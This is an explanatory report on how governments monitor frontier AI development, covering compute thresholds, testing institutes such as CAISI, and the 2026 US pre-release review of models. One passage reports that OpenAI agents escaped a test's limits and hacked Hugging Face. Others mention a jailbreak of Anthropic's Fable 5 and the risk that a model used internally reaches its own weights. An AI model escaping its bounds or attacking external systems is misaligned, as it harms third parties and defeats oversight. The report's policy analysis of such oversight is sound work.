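# Government monitoring bodies and compute-linked access agreements for frontier AI

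## Why governments monitor AI development and why they count computing power

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. Only a handful of companies can build them, and governments, researchers and the companies themselves have proposed ways to monitor that work. One is the monitoring body, a standing organisation that regularly gathers information on frontier AI development, with or without power to act on it. Another is the compute-linked access agreement. Compute is the computing power used to train and run AI models, and it comes from specialised chips in data centres. Under these agreements, either a buyer receives chips in return for letting inspectors see how it uses them, or a country hosts chips in return for its people getting to use frontier models.

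Most of these schemes are meant to give governments information they lack. Developers know what their unreleased models can do, but governments mostly find out late.

### What developers know and governments do not

Jess Whittlestone, a Cambridge researcher, and Jack Clark of the AI company Anthropic described the problem in *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* (2021), before chatbots made it widely known. They pointed to facial recognition and deepfakes, which had surprised governments despite a decade of visible research. Without ongoing measurement, they predicted, the gap in knowledge between state and industry would widen, and hurried, badly informed laws would follow. Whittlestone and Clark proposed that governments track published research, benchmark scores and products on sale, but see no more of a company's work than an ordinary customer could.

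Governments that examined only public models would now miss a great deal, because the strongest systems have not been released. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), a report for the news site Axios, draws on more than two dozen anonymous sources, who described unreleased models at both companies as far more powerful than the public ones. There is also some public evidence, since an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of the company's Claude model to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which had been an open problem for more than 150 years. In *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) expects the gap to grow. Releasing a model takes safeguards, legal work and extra training that a company's own research does not need, and Patel argues that a company racing to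 build the next model has less and less reason to do this work. Patel would forbid developers to use a model to build its successor until the public has had it for at least 90 days, which would make release a form of disclosure.

Even an outside evaluator with good access can pass on only part of what it sees. Anthropic let METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, examine internal data and documents to judge how far AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR (2026), in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, shared its main conclusions freely but disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the supporting evidence METR found most informative. A committee of the UK House of Commons then asked for the full text. Pip White, who heads Anthropic in the UK and Ireland, refused on 4 December 2026. White (2026), in *METR's Report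 on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, said that the missing material could speed up other developers, and accepted that its absence makes METR's work hard to verify. The committee's chair, Liam Byrne, replied the same day under the same title (2026) and asked for a confidential copy by 11 December. White's commercial argument is a good one against publication but much weaker against a confidential reading, which is all Byrne now wants.

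Britain's AI Security Institute, a state testing body, continues to test the most capable models before deployment, according to a ministerial answer of 3 December that the UK Parliament published as *USA: Anthropic* (2026). But a company may never deploy a model that it keeps for its own research. Sastry, Heim and colleagues warned in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that internal use can also be more dangerous than deployment, because a model inside the company may have easier access to private code and its own weights, the trained numbers that make up the model.

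Information about accidents can be just as incomplete. In July 2026, several agents built by OpenAI escaped the limits of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts models and datasets. About seven weeks later, Chi Onwurah, chair of the Commons science committee, was still asking the AI minister what reporting requirements covered such an incident and whether they were adequate (House of Commons letter, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026).

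### Monitoring, testing, licensing and enforcement

Arguments about AI oversight often confuse four activities. Monitoring is the regular gathering of information; Whittlestone and Clark define it as measurement sustained over time. Testing examines a particular model, and is usually called pre-release review when an outside body does it before public release. Licensing makes it unlawful to do certain things, such as train or release a model, without permission. Enforcement penalizes developers that break a rule, with measures ranging from a fine to the loss of their chips.

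A body can do one of these without the rest, though one can lead to another. Haydn Belfield, a Cambridge researcher, observed in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024) that until recently governments learned of a new frontier model when the developer announced it, or sooner if the developer chose to tell them. Under Belfield's plan, companies first notify the government of a planned training run. Later they must also submit a risk assessment, and later still they must wait for approval, as rocket launch operators do. The requirements for releasing a model progress in the same way, from sharing the company's own test results to needing a regulator's consent. Whether this gradual approach is an advantage depends on one's view of requiring approval. It also makes labels unreliable. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New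 De Facto AI*, calls an American arrangement "licensing" although it is formally voluntary.

### Why policymakers reach for compute

A rule about frontier models needs a test of which models it covers. People worry about dangerous capabilities, but these are hard to use as a test because, as Belfield says, people often discover what a model can do only after training, or even after release. Compute is easier to know in advance, because a developer has to plan a large training run and secure the chips for it. This is the reason for compute thresholds, which set an amount of training compute above which a duty applies, such as notifying a government.

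Sastry and colleagues give four reasons why compute is a practical thing to govern. Large clusters of chips are hard to hide because they use so much power; 20,000 Nvidia H100 chips draw more than 25 megawatts, excluding cooling. Whoever holds a chip can stop others from using it, whereas data, algorithms and model weights spread by copying. The US government tried and failed to restrict the RSA encryption algorithm in the 1970s. Chips also come in countable units with measurable speeds, and very few firms make them.

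The supply chain for AI chips starts with a designer, usually Nvidia, which had over 90% of the market for data-centre graphics chips when Sastry and colleagues wrote. TSMC in Taiwan manufactures the chips; the UN Scientific Advisory Board, in *Verification of Frontier AI*, puts TSMC's share of the most advanced AI chips at about 90%. To print the finest circuit patterns, TSMC depends on extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which only ASML of the Netherlands makes. The finished chips go into data centres, many of which belong to a few large cloud providers. AI developers either rent time there or run their own chips. Many steps in this chain have between one and three manufacturers. Belfield compares this with the nuclear trade, where each of the sensitive goods that supplier states control has between 6 and 59.

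Sastry and colleagues argue that control over that supply chain would let policymakers see who is able to build what, steer chips towards projects they favour, and withhold chips from developers that break the rules. The 19 co-authors differed widely over which of these uses would be desirable, and they list many drawbacks. Satellites cannot find underground data centres or show what runs inside the ones they do find. To learn that, a government would need the owners to report on their customers, which would compromise some privacy and trade secrets. Control over chips could concentrate power in whoever exercises it. Some small, specialised models may be dangerous even with very little compute, and strict rationing encourages smuggling. Better algorithms also reduce the compute needed for a given capability, so any fixed threshold becomes less effective over time.

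### Estimating the compute behind a model

Engineers measure training compute in FLOP, floating-point operations, each of which is a single arithmetic step. A short formula gives a good estimate:

C ≈ 6ND

Here C is the training compute, N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets) and D is the number of tokens (the small pieces of text on which the model trains). The six is the approximate number of arithmetic operations per parameter for each token. Passing a token forward through the network takes about 2N operations, because each parameter contributes about one multiplication and one addition. Working backwards through the network to calculate how to adjust each parameter takes about twice as many, or 4N, which brings the total to 6N per token. Kaplan and colleagues (2020) used this count in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, and *Holistic Scaling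 Laws for Optimal Mixture-of-Experts Architecture Optimization* (2026) still describes it as a widely adopted heuristic.

N should include only active parameters. Many recent models have a mixture-of-experts design, in which each token passes through a few parts of the network and the rest stay idle. Take a model with 10¹² active parameters and a training set of 2 × 10¹³ tokens:

C ≈ 6 × 10¹² × 2 × 10¹³ = 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP

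How long that takes depends on the chips. An H100 has a theoretical peak close to 10¹⁵ FLOP per second in the number format that developers commonly use for training, and language-model training typically achieves between 20% and 60% of that peak, according to *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study by Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) for the European Commission's research centre. A sustained 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second per chip is therefore a reasonable middle figure. At that rate, a cluster of 100,000 H100s performs 4 × 10¹⁹ operations per second and finishes the run in 3 × 10⁶ seconds, or about 35 days. The same run takes about 69 days at 20% of peak and about 23 days at 60%. Scaling up the power figures that Sastry and colleagues use gives roughly 130 megawatts for the cluster's chips and servers alone. Elon Musk's company xAI already had 100,000 H100s running in Memphis in July 2024.

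The formula works well for real models. For Meta's Llama 3.1, with 405 billion parameters, it gives 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about 6% lower than the 4.06 × 10²⁵ that Erben and colleagues got from a detailed calculation. The European Commission's guidance uses the same arithmetic. PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* reports an example in which a model with 3.8 billion parameters, trained on 3.3 trillion tokens, takes 7.5 × 10²² FLOP, which is almost exactly 6ND. The estimate is less accurate for very long training texts, because relating distant words to one another takes a good deal of extra computation.

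A regulator can also estimate computing power from the hardware, by multiplying the number of chips by their peak speed, the running time and the share of the peak achieved. Erben and colleagues prefer this method for regulation because it doesn't require details of a model's architecture or data, which developers guard closely, and because a cloud provider can help check the figures. It misses any work the developer does on somebody else's machines. Where both methods are possible, they usually agree, and at worst they differ by a factor of about two. That is accurate enough to tell a frontier model from a small one, but it leaves room for dispute close to a threshold.

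### Structured access and the two kinds of exchange

Counting chips shows how much computing a developer does but little about the resulting model. To learn about the model, someone has to use or examine it, and developers rarely want to hand it over. Shevlane (2022), in *Structured Access*, named the usual compromise. Structured access is a controlled interaction between an AI system and its user, meant to prevent harmful use and to stop the user from getting round the restrictions by modifying or reproducing the system. Shevlane starts from the idea that a model is both information, in the form of a file that anyone holding it can copy, and a tool. A cloud service lets people use the tool without receiving the file. The developer can then vet users, watch for abuse and withdraw a capability that turns out to be harmful, none of which is possible once the weights are on the internet. Shevlane's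 early example was OpenAI's GPT-3, which approved users reached through a web interface. Shevlane wrote mainly about customers, but the idea extends to inspectors, and Belfield expects independent safety testers to need structured access and perhaps the weights as well. Shevlane also allows that governments could regulate developers' decisions about access.

Compute-linked agreements trade in this kind of access, and the trade can run in two directions. In one, a country or company that wants advanced chips accepts conditions on their use and lets somebody verify that it complies, for example through usage reports or visits to confirm that the chips are still in place and haven't been tampered with. Belfield would apply this to both companies and states. Companies could amass large numbers of chips only if they submitted to oversight, and states could import advanced chips only if they met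 an international agency's standards. Chip sales to the Gulf states on security conditions are a looser version of this arrangement.

In the other direction, a country offers a developer land, power and permission to build, or the chips themselves, and in return its researchers, firms or public agencies get access to frontier models on agreed terms. Australia's plan to trade data centre sites for access to models is one example. A country making such a deal is worried more about being shut out than about a developer hiding something.

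The two directions give the parties different leverage over each other. A chip supplier loses most of its leverage once the chips are delivered, and keeps the rest mainly because the buyer wants the next shipment. A host country has a data centre on its soil, but in return it gets an account on a system that someone else controls. The system's owner can revoke that access, which Shevlane counts as a safety feature but the host sees as a risk.

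Export controls underpin the inspection bargain. These laws require a government licence to send certain goods, software or technology to foreign countries or people. Officials list the controlled items by technical characteristics, which is easy to do for chips. They can grant a licence, refuse it, or grant it on conditions about who may use the goods and where they must stay. These conditions let the controls govern the buyer's conduct as well as the shipment. The United States also applies its controls to some foreign-made products that depend on American technology, so they reach factories in Taiwan. Export controls work best at a border, however. The UN board notes that smugglers can divert chips before installation, and that a developer can rent data centre capacity in another jurisdiction without moving any chips across a border.

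### Three questions for every case

Monitoring offices, licensing bills and chip deals look very different, but the same three questions apply to each. The first concerns design: who runs the arrangement and pays for it, what a developer must reveal, and whether it must do so before training, before release or only afterwards. The second is who can enforce the arrangement, and how. Some arrangements rest on statute or contract, some on a supplier's ability to withhold chips, and some only on goodwill. The third is whether the arrangement can adapt as AI changes. A training run of the size worked out above takes about five weeks and a new law often takes years, so somebody needs the authority to change any rule that names a number or a technique.

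## Government measurement offices and AI testing institutes

The mildest kind of monitoring body only takes measurements. In 2021, Whittlestone and Clark proposed an early and unusually detailed design for one. Governments have since built something rather different, partly because AI companies stopped publishing the information the design relied on.

### The 2021 measurement plan

The process starts when a government department has a question about AI. Officials look for an existing measure that would answer it, pay researchers to create one if there is none, and then repeat the measurement regularly to track change.

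Some of this work concerns products already in use, and the main example is facial recognition. In 2018 the Gender Shades research project tested commercial systems and found that they performed unevenly across genders and skin types. IBM updated its software in response. The following year the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal measurement laboratory, tested more than a hundred systems and also found large demographic differences. These were occasional audits, but Whittlestone and Clark wanted governments to test continuously, because developers keep updating their systems and a good result soon goes out of date.

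The office would also follow research that had not yet reached the market. Staff would count papers by subfield, track scores on standard tests, and read individual papers to work out how much compute and data each result took. A jump in those inputs might give an earlier warning than a jump in performance. In areas that mattered to a ministry, such as medical diagnosis or cyberattacks, the office would judge how close the research was to practical use. Some fields lack good measures. Robotics results are hard to compare across laboratories because physical set-ups differ and the hardware often breaks, so a government might sponsor a competition in which everyone attempts the same task.

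Whittlestone and Clark wanted the state itself to set the objectives and keep the datasets, indexes and search tools, while universities and companies could do specialised work under contract. This would build up a staff of civil servants who understood the technology. It would also avoid dependence on industry-funded measurements, which they expected to serve narrow commercial interests.

Regulators could use the results to check whether products still met the rules. Public rankings could reward fairer or more energy-efficient systems, much as the Energy Star label does for appliances. Ministries could compare their country's research with that of others and direct grants accordingly. If AI for attacking computer systems were advancing faster than AI for defending them, a government could put more money into defence.

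Whittlestone and Clark advised starting with small pilots, each answering a question that a government department had asked. One would examine who is missing from common training datasets. Another would use publication records to identify a country's research strengths, and a third would run contests to find flaws in widely used vision systems. Others would log harms caused by AI, track which sectors were adopting it, and record who controlled the talent, data and chips. They worried most that a measurement body would be poorly connected to the rest of government and produce figures that no decision-maker needed.

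The plan was cheap and needed no company's cooperation, but it depended on developers continuing to publish.

### Asking the companies

In March 2023 OpenAI released GPT-4 without disclosing its size, training compute or data, citing competition and safety. *Keeping an eye on AI* (2023), a study by Britain's Ada Lovelace Institute, surveyed the private projects that tracked AI and found that many were limited by their reliance on public information. The research group Epoch, for instance, had catalogued more than 500 models, but it depended on what developers published and on its own estimates, so it would miss unreleased models. The AI Incident Database relied on news stories and volunteers, which skewed it towards spectacular failures.

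The institute's remedy was to use powers that only a government has. Britain could require developers to report compute and training data in a standard form, and require cloud providers to obtain this documentation before renting out their machines. For commercially sensitive details, the institute proposed that companies give early warning of new systems in return for regulatory guidance. If companies withheld this information, Parliament could make disclosure compulsory above a set level of risk. One suggested pilot was to ask frontier developers to tell the government when they began a large training run.

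The study also gave reasons to keep expectations modest. Regulators can learn about systems before they reach the market through regulatory sandboxes, in which companies try out products under supervision. But almost two thirds of the regulators interviewed for a 2019 UN-backed survey of financial sandboxes had significantly underestimated the resources they would need. Britain's legal powers also mostly end at its borders, and much frontier development happens elsewhere.

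*Proposing a Foundation Model Information-Sharing Regime for the UK*, by Mulani and Whittlestone, turned the same idea into a practical procedure. The Centre for the Governance of AI published it in June 2023. Under the proposed voluntary pilot, a developer would send the government's Office for Artificial Intelligence a "training run report" listing the planned compute, the number, type and location of the chips, and the tests it had run for dangerous capabilities, with their results. The developer would file a first version before training, ideally at least a month ahead, and fuller versions during training and before and after release. A policy manager and two technical experts could run the whole scheme.

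That same week, three leading AI companies had promised the British government early access to their models. Mulani and Whittlestone welcomed this but did not think it could replace the reports. An official testing a finished model cannot tell how much compute went into it, may lack the skill to repeat the developer's tests, and learns nothing until training is over. They also acknowledged that under their scheme, reports might leak to competitors. A company that had to hand over alarming results might also decide not to run the tests, so they suggested assurances about how the government would use the information, and possibly protection from liability.

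### Britain's institute

Britain chose to seek access to models rather than reports on training. In April 2023 the government announced £100 million for a Foundation Model Taskforce. The taskforce became the AI Safety Institute that November, at the time of the international AI summit at Bletchley Park, and the AI Security Institute in February 2025. Its researchers test whether models have dangerous abilities in areas such as biology and cyberattacks, and how easily users can get round the safeguards. The institute also gives away its testing software, Inspect, so other bodies can repeat its methods.

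The British institute is the largest of its kind, with more than 100 technical staff by 2025. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, puts the American counterpart's $10 million a year at about one-eighth of the British budget, which implies a British budget of roughly $80 million. But the British institute has no legal power to demand a model, and no British law requires a developer to file the sort of report that Mulani and Whittlestone described. The institute therefore generally learns of a new model when its developer offers it for testing.

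### The American reporting duty of 2023

Reporting was briefly compulsory in the United States. On 30 October 2023 President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law, to require reports from AI developers. Any company training or planning to train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations had to describe the training, say who held the model weights and how it protected them, and hand over its safety test results. The threshold was 10²³ operations for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report the clusters too.

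No model public at the time is thought to have used 10²⁶ FLOP in training. Llama 3.1, released the following summer, used well below that. The cluster of 100,000 H100 chips described earlier would pass the threshold after about 29 days of training at the middle rate given there. The separate threshold for clusters, 10²⁰ operations per second at theoretical peak, also corresponds to about 100,000 H100s, or half that number using the chips' faster, less precise arithmetic. The duty would therefore have covered very few companies, and all of them could have afforded the paperwork.

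The order gave developers 90 days to begin reporting. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a regulation to make the reports quarterly. A regulation would have taken longer to undo than a presidential order, but the department had not finished it when President Trump took office on 20 January 2025 and revoked the order the same day. The reporting duty had been in force for just under a year.

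This is a fairly clean test of duties that rest on executive action. The advantage was speed, since a president could impose in three months a duty that Congress had not passed at all. But ending the duty took only a signature, and companies did not have to challenge it in court or lobby for repeal. The order was also short of funding. *AI Highlights from the Biden Administrations FY2025 Budget Proposal*, a brief from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, describes a $65 million request to carry out the order's central parts. The new institute at NIST had received $10 million for fiscal 2024, while NIST's overall budget fell by more than 10%, according to *Robust Funding for Federal AI Capacity* (2025), a memo from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation.

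### CAISI and its testing agreements

The US AI Safety Institute outlasted the order. In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), with a new mandate that put more weight on national security and foreign AI. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* presented CAISI as "pro-innovation" and "pro-science". The voluntary testing agreements also continued. The first two, with Anthropic and OpenAI, date from August 2024, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. CAISI later renegotiated them to match the new administration's priorities.

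On 5 May 2026 CAISI added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, government evaluators can test a model before its public release, assess it again afterward, and do joint research with the developer. They can work in classified settings, and experts from other agencies can take part. By that date CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of leading models that were still unreleased.

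Developers often give evaluators versions of their models with the safeguards reduced or removed. A released model will usually refuse to help design a pathogen, so testing it mostly measures how well the refusals work. Without the safeguards, evaluators can measure the model's knowledge, and so what someone could do with the model after stealing the weights or getting past the refusals. Whittlestone and Clark had asked only for the access an ordinary customer has, which would not allow this test.

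CAISI's description of the agreements mentions no penalty and no power to delay a release. If a test finds a problem, the centre can tell the developer and brief the rest of the government, but the developer decides whether to make what NIST calls "voluntary product improvements". A June 2026 executive order has since added a voluntary framework for early government access.

The centre's leadership has been less stable than its agreements. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* reported that Collin Burns, a former Anthropic employee, had lost the director's job after four days. Chris Fall replaced him but resigned in July after three months, as Bennet (2026) reported in *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*. The head of NIST has been acting director since. By October the administration had renamed the centre again, as the Center for Advancing Innovation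 and Standards for Super Intelligence. The centre had also stopped publishing its evaluations, and in August members of Congress began asking why, according to ABC News. The same report contrasts this with car safety, where federal researchers crash-test cars, publish the results and set national standards.

### The international network

Several other countries have created institutes modeled on the British and American ones. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes met in San Francisco in November 2024 with ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. In December 2025 the members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

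The network mainly works to make tests comparable. It has no inspectors and cannot compel anyone to do anything. For the first joint exercise, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Llama 3.1's general knowledge, its performance in several languages and whether it invented facts missing from a supplied text. Meta had already published the model's weights, so the institutes did not need its permission. Sharing tests of closed models is harder, because each institute has its own agreements with developers and its own duty to protect their secrets.

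Mulani and Whittlestone foresaw that developers facing overlapping requests may give each body less, or worse, information. Common methods could still help with this problem. In August 2026 the Institute for Progress, a think tank in Washington, recommended that countries with such institutes also cooperate on the newer tasks of developing guidelines for managing the risks of AI that automates AI research and developing the technical means to verify that others are keeping to an agreement.

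### What consent gives and withholds

These institutes can change quickly because they have no formal rules to amend. CAISI moved from the Biden administration's priorities to the Trump administration's without a new law, and began working on the security of AI agents as developers started to release them. If a test becomes too easy, the staff can write a harder one.

The same freedom leaves the institutes vulnerable, because an administration that can redirect a testing programme within weeks can also stop it from publishing. Both have happened recently at CAISI.

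Access is the larger weakness, though there is some merit to the argument that voluntary access can go deeper than compulsory disclosure. A company under a legal duty may hand over only what the law lists, whereas CAISI's partners regularly provide models without safeguards, which the 2023 order never required. Developers also benefit, since government experts may know things about weapons or hostile hackers that a company cannot easily learn, and OpenAI has asked policymakers to give CAISI more money and support.

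A developer that consents to testing can still choose which model is tested and when, and can withdraw. Five companies had agreements by May 2026, and Meta was not among those named in the announcements. The institutes, like anyone else, can examine models with public weights without consent, and CAISI has published an evaluation of models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. The institutes still need developers' permission to examine the most capable closed models.

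The 2023 duty required developers to tell the government when a large training run was planned or under way, but it didn't let officials try the model. The testing agreements give officials a model to try, but NIST's description of them mentions no obligation for developers to reveal what they are training. Combining a short compulsory notice with voluntary testing would give the government more information than either alone, and would be a much lighter measure than a licence. Some bills in Congress go further and would give CAISI its own legal powers.

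### The argument over CAISI's budget

In August 2026 the Institute for Progress urged Congress to give CAISI at least $84 million a year. The figure comes from the think tank's earlier estimate of the cost of all the centre's tasks under the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. The think tank assumed a salary of $195,200 per employee and multiplied it by 1.8 to cover other employment costs, giving about $351,000. For the recommended 184 staff, this comes to $64.7 million. Overhead adds 10%, raising the amount to $71.1 million. Adding 10% of that amount for contracts and grants and 8% for computing brings the total to $83.9 million.

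Developing tests and standards is the largest block of technical work, at $24.6 million. Running the tests and monitoring the field would cost $13.7 million. The 8% for computing looks low for an organisation that has to run many AI agents through long tasks, unless developers provide the computing free, which would make the organisation depend on them in one more way. The think tank now treats $84 million as a minimum, because preparing for automated AI research would cost substantially more.

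Congress had already argued about the amount in June, when the House science committee unanimously approved a bill to put CAISI into law. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that the bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, called its own funding level "insufficient" and offered an amendment to raise it fivefold, then withdrew it. Obernolte admitted that nobody yet knew the right figure. The committee's chairman, Brian Babin, also favoured more money but wanted to settle the sum later, so as not to endanger the bill. The proposals are far apart:

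| Annual amount | Basis |
|---|---|
| Up to $10 million | Congress's appropriation for fiscal 2026 |
| $15 million | The same, plus half of a two-year, $10 million federal technology loan |
| $20 million | House committee bill, fiscal 2027 to 2032 |
| $26 million | Institute for Progress, for a "limited" CAISI with basic tests |
| $27 million | White House request for fiscal 2027 |
| $84 million | Institute for Progress, for an "equipped" CAISI |
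| $100 million | Obernolte's withdrawn amendment |
| $850 million | The same share of government spending as Britain's institute receives |

The White House's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, has also told lawmakers that CAISI would benefit from more resources, according to FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. But CAISI may be the wrong body to enlarge. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration's AI Agenda* argues that no existing federal institution has the necessary flexibility, scale and technical depth. It proposes a new federally funded laboratory, sponsored by the Commerce Department, to work on security risks, standards and export controls. Such a laboratory might recruit more easily than a government office, but it would take time to set up and would still need developers' consent to test their unreleased models.

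The Institute for Progress considers CAISI's autonomy more important than its size. It wants the centre to have a direct line to a senior White House or cabinet official and to place staff inside the AI companies. It also wants CAISI to sign contracts with those companies, for example to subsidise computing for their safety teams. Such subsidies would make CAISI a funder of the companies it tests, so it would need to keep the two roles carefully separate.

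The centre now seems to have a line to the White House. In October the administration was planning to move three of the centre's senior officials there, to report to Kratsios and to the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). Some observers expect the move to bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money, ABC News reports, while critics fear that officials will soften its findings to suit the industry. These critics think CAISI is now too close to the people making decisions, whereas Whittlestone and Clark had worried about an office too far from them. Outsiders could better judge whether findings were being softened if the centre resumed publishing its evaluations.

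## The United States review of models before release in 2026

CAISI's testing agreements leave the decision to release a model with its developer. Between June and August 2026, the Trump administration took over much of that decision without a new law from Congress, beginning with an executive order that explicitly did not create a licensing requirement.

### The executive order of 2 June

In April Anthropic announced that its Mythos model was exceptionally good at hacking. President Trump responded on 2 June by signing Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. Most of the order concerns the defence of computer networks, but section 3 deals with new AI models. It gave agencies 60 days to develop classified tests of how well models can carry out cyber operations and to design a voluntary framework. The director of the National Security Agency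 would use the tests to decide which models count as a "covered frontier model". Under the framework, a developer could give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days, and the two would together choose "trusted partners" to receive the model early.

The 30 days come before release to those partners. The law firm King & Spalding describes them as 30 days before public release, but if the partners get the model first, the public waits more than 30 days.

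President Trump's order uses a model's capability to determine whether it is covered, whereas President Biden's 2023 order used a compute threshold. Officials therefore need a working model to test, and because the tests are classified, a developer has to ask the government whether its model is covered.

Under section 3(c) of the order, nothing in section 3 authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". The White House also posted on social media that it was not overseeing AI models, and called such oversight government overreach. But section 3(c) applies only to section 3. Section 5 preserves every power that agencies already have by law, so a department with an older power to block a model could still use it. Section 5 also gives nobody a right to enforce the order in court.

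Early critics raised different objections to the order. Olaizola Rosenblat (2026), in *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, considered it a useful basis for regulation but wanted it to be mandatory. Heath (2026), in *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State*, objected that it relied on broad executive discretion and bypassed ordinary rulemaking. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) noted that major developers might decline to take part, or that 30 days might be too short to find the risks.

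### The directive on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two versions of the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to a small group of partners for defensive security work. Within days, Amazon researchers reportedly found a way around the safeguards (a "jailbreak"). *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) recounts that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, took the findings to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. An official told Axios that the administration first tried to get Anthropic to pause the release, and turned to export controls when that failed (*Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI*, 2026).

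Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June. It required the company, until further notice, to get a licence before providing either model to any destination abroad or to any "foreign person" anywhere. The export regulations define a foreign person as anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful resident, or any company incorporated abroad. The requirement therefore applied to foreigners living in the United States and to Anthropic's own foreign staff. PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models* cites a Bloomberg report that the letter also threatened criminal charges.

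Americans could in principle have kept using both models. But the letter took effect immediately, and Anthropic explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. It therefore switched both models off for everyone, including customers in allied countries. Australia's plan to trade data centre sites for access to models addresses this kind of risk.

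Access to the models returned in stages. On 26 June Lutnick allowed a list of organisations to use Mythos 5. The permission also covered foreign employees of those organisations and of Anthropic. Anthropic had committed to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases", according to the letter quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access on 1 July.

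By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. It blocks over 99% of attempts to use the technique Amazon found, but it also blocks more coding requests that are harmless. The company had also promised the government expanded early access to its most capable models and their safeguards, prompt warning of serious jailbreaks, and computing power for official testing. The government runs no licensing scheme for AI models, but Lutnick wrote on X that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5" (quoted in Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*).

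### The limited release of GPT-5.6

OpenAI was preparing to release a new model, GPT-5.6, while Fable was still offline. The White House's cyber and science offices asked OpenAI to release the model first to a small set of government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes this as the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch.

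OpenAI agreed to the requested delay without any public legal order. On 26 June, the day Lutnick partly released Mythos, it opened a preview to around 20 companies. OpenAI wrote in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that it had shared the participants' identities with the government, while Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reports that the government had approved them. OpenAI added that this process should not become "the long-term default", because it kept the best tools from the people who needed them, including cyber defenders. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called the restriction "bad news". The administration reportedly agreed to a broad launch on 8 July, after 12 days of preview.

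### The unpublished framework

On 4 August officials presented the voluntary framework to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies at a White House meeting, and the companies agreed to it. The administration decided not to publish the framework, so most of what outsiders know comes from leaks. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, reports that it covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities that present national security risks. A person familiar with the briefing told Nolan that officials had not clearly defined "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk". Developers submit a model that is nearly ready to launch, and officials from several agencies review it for up to 30 days.

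During the review, the model reportedly stays in a high-security environment that logs access in detail and limits use by the developer's own employees. Most oversight schemes don't cover a company's internal use of an unreleased model, so this would be a rare official limit on it. However, it would do little to restrict use in the months before submission, when staff may already be using the model for research.

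The secrecy has hurt smaller developers most, because only a handful of companies took part in the discussions. Open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to run, appear to fall outside the framework. That spares their developers some work and might help them catch up. But some of these companies fear that customers will prefer closed models with apparent government approval, and they don't know whether they could submit a model for review if they wanted to. The exclusion also covers the Chinese open-weight models that most worry US officials.

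There is a reasonable case for keeping the tests secret, since developers could train a model to do well on published questions and hackers might learn from them. Hiding the rules that determine which models need review is much harder to justify. As Americans for Responsible Innovation put it, "If only tech companies know what's in the rulebook, it doesn't work."

The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, when Conner noted that it remained unclear which models it covers, who may read it, and whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. The last question matters to Britain's AI Security Institute because it depends on developers offering it their models.

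### Whether using a model counts as an export

The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) identifies two legal powers that Lutnick relied on. One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations, which lets the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security inform a company that it needs a licence for particular transactions.

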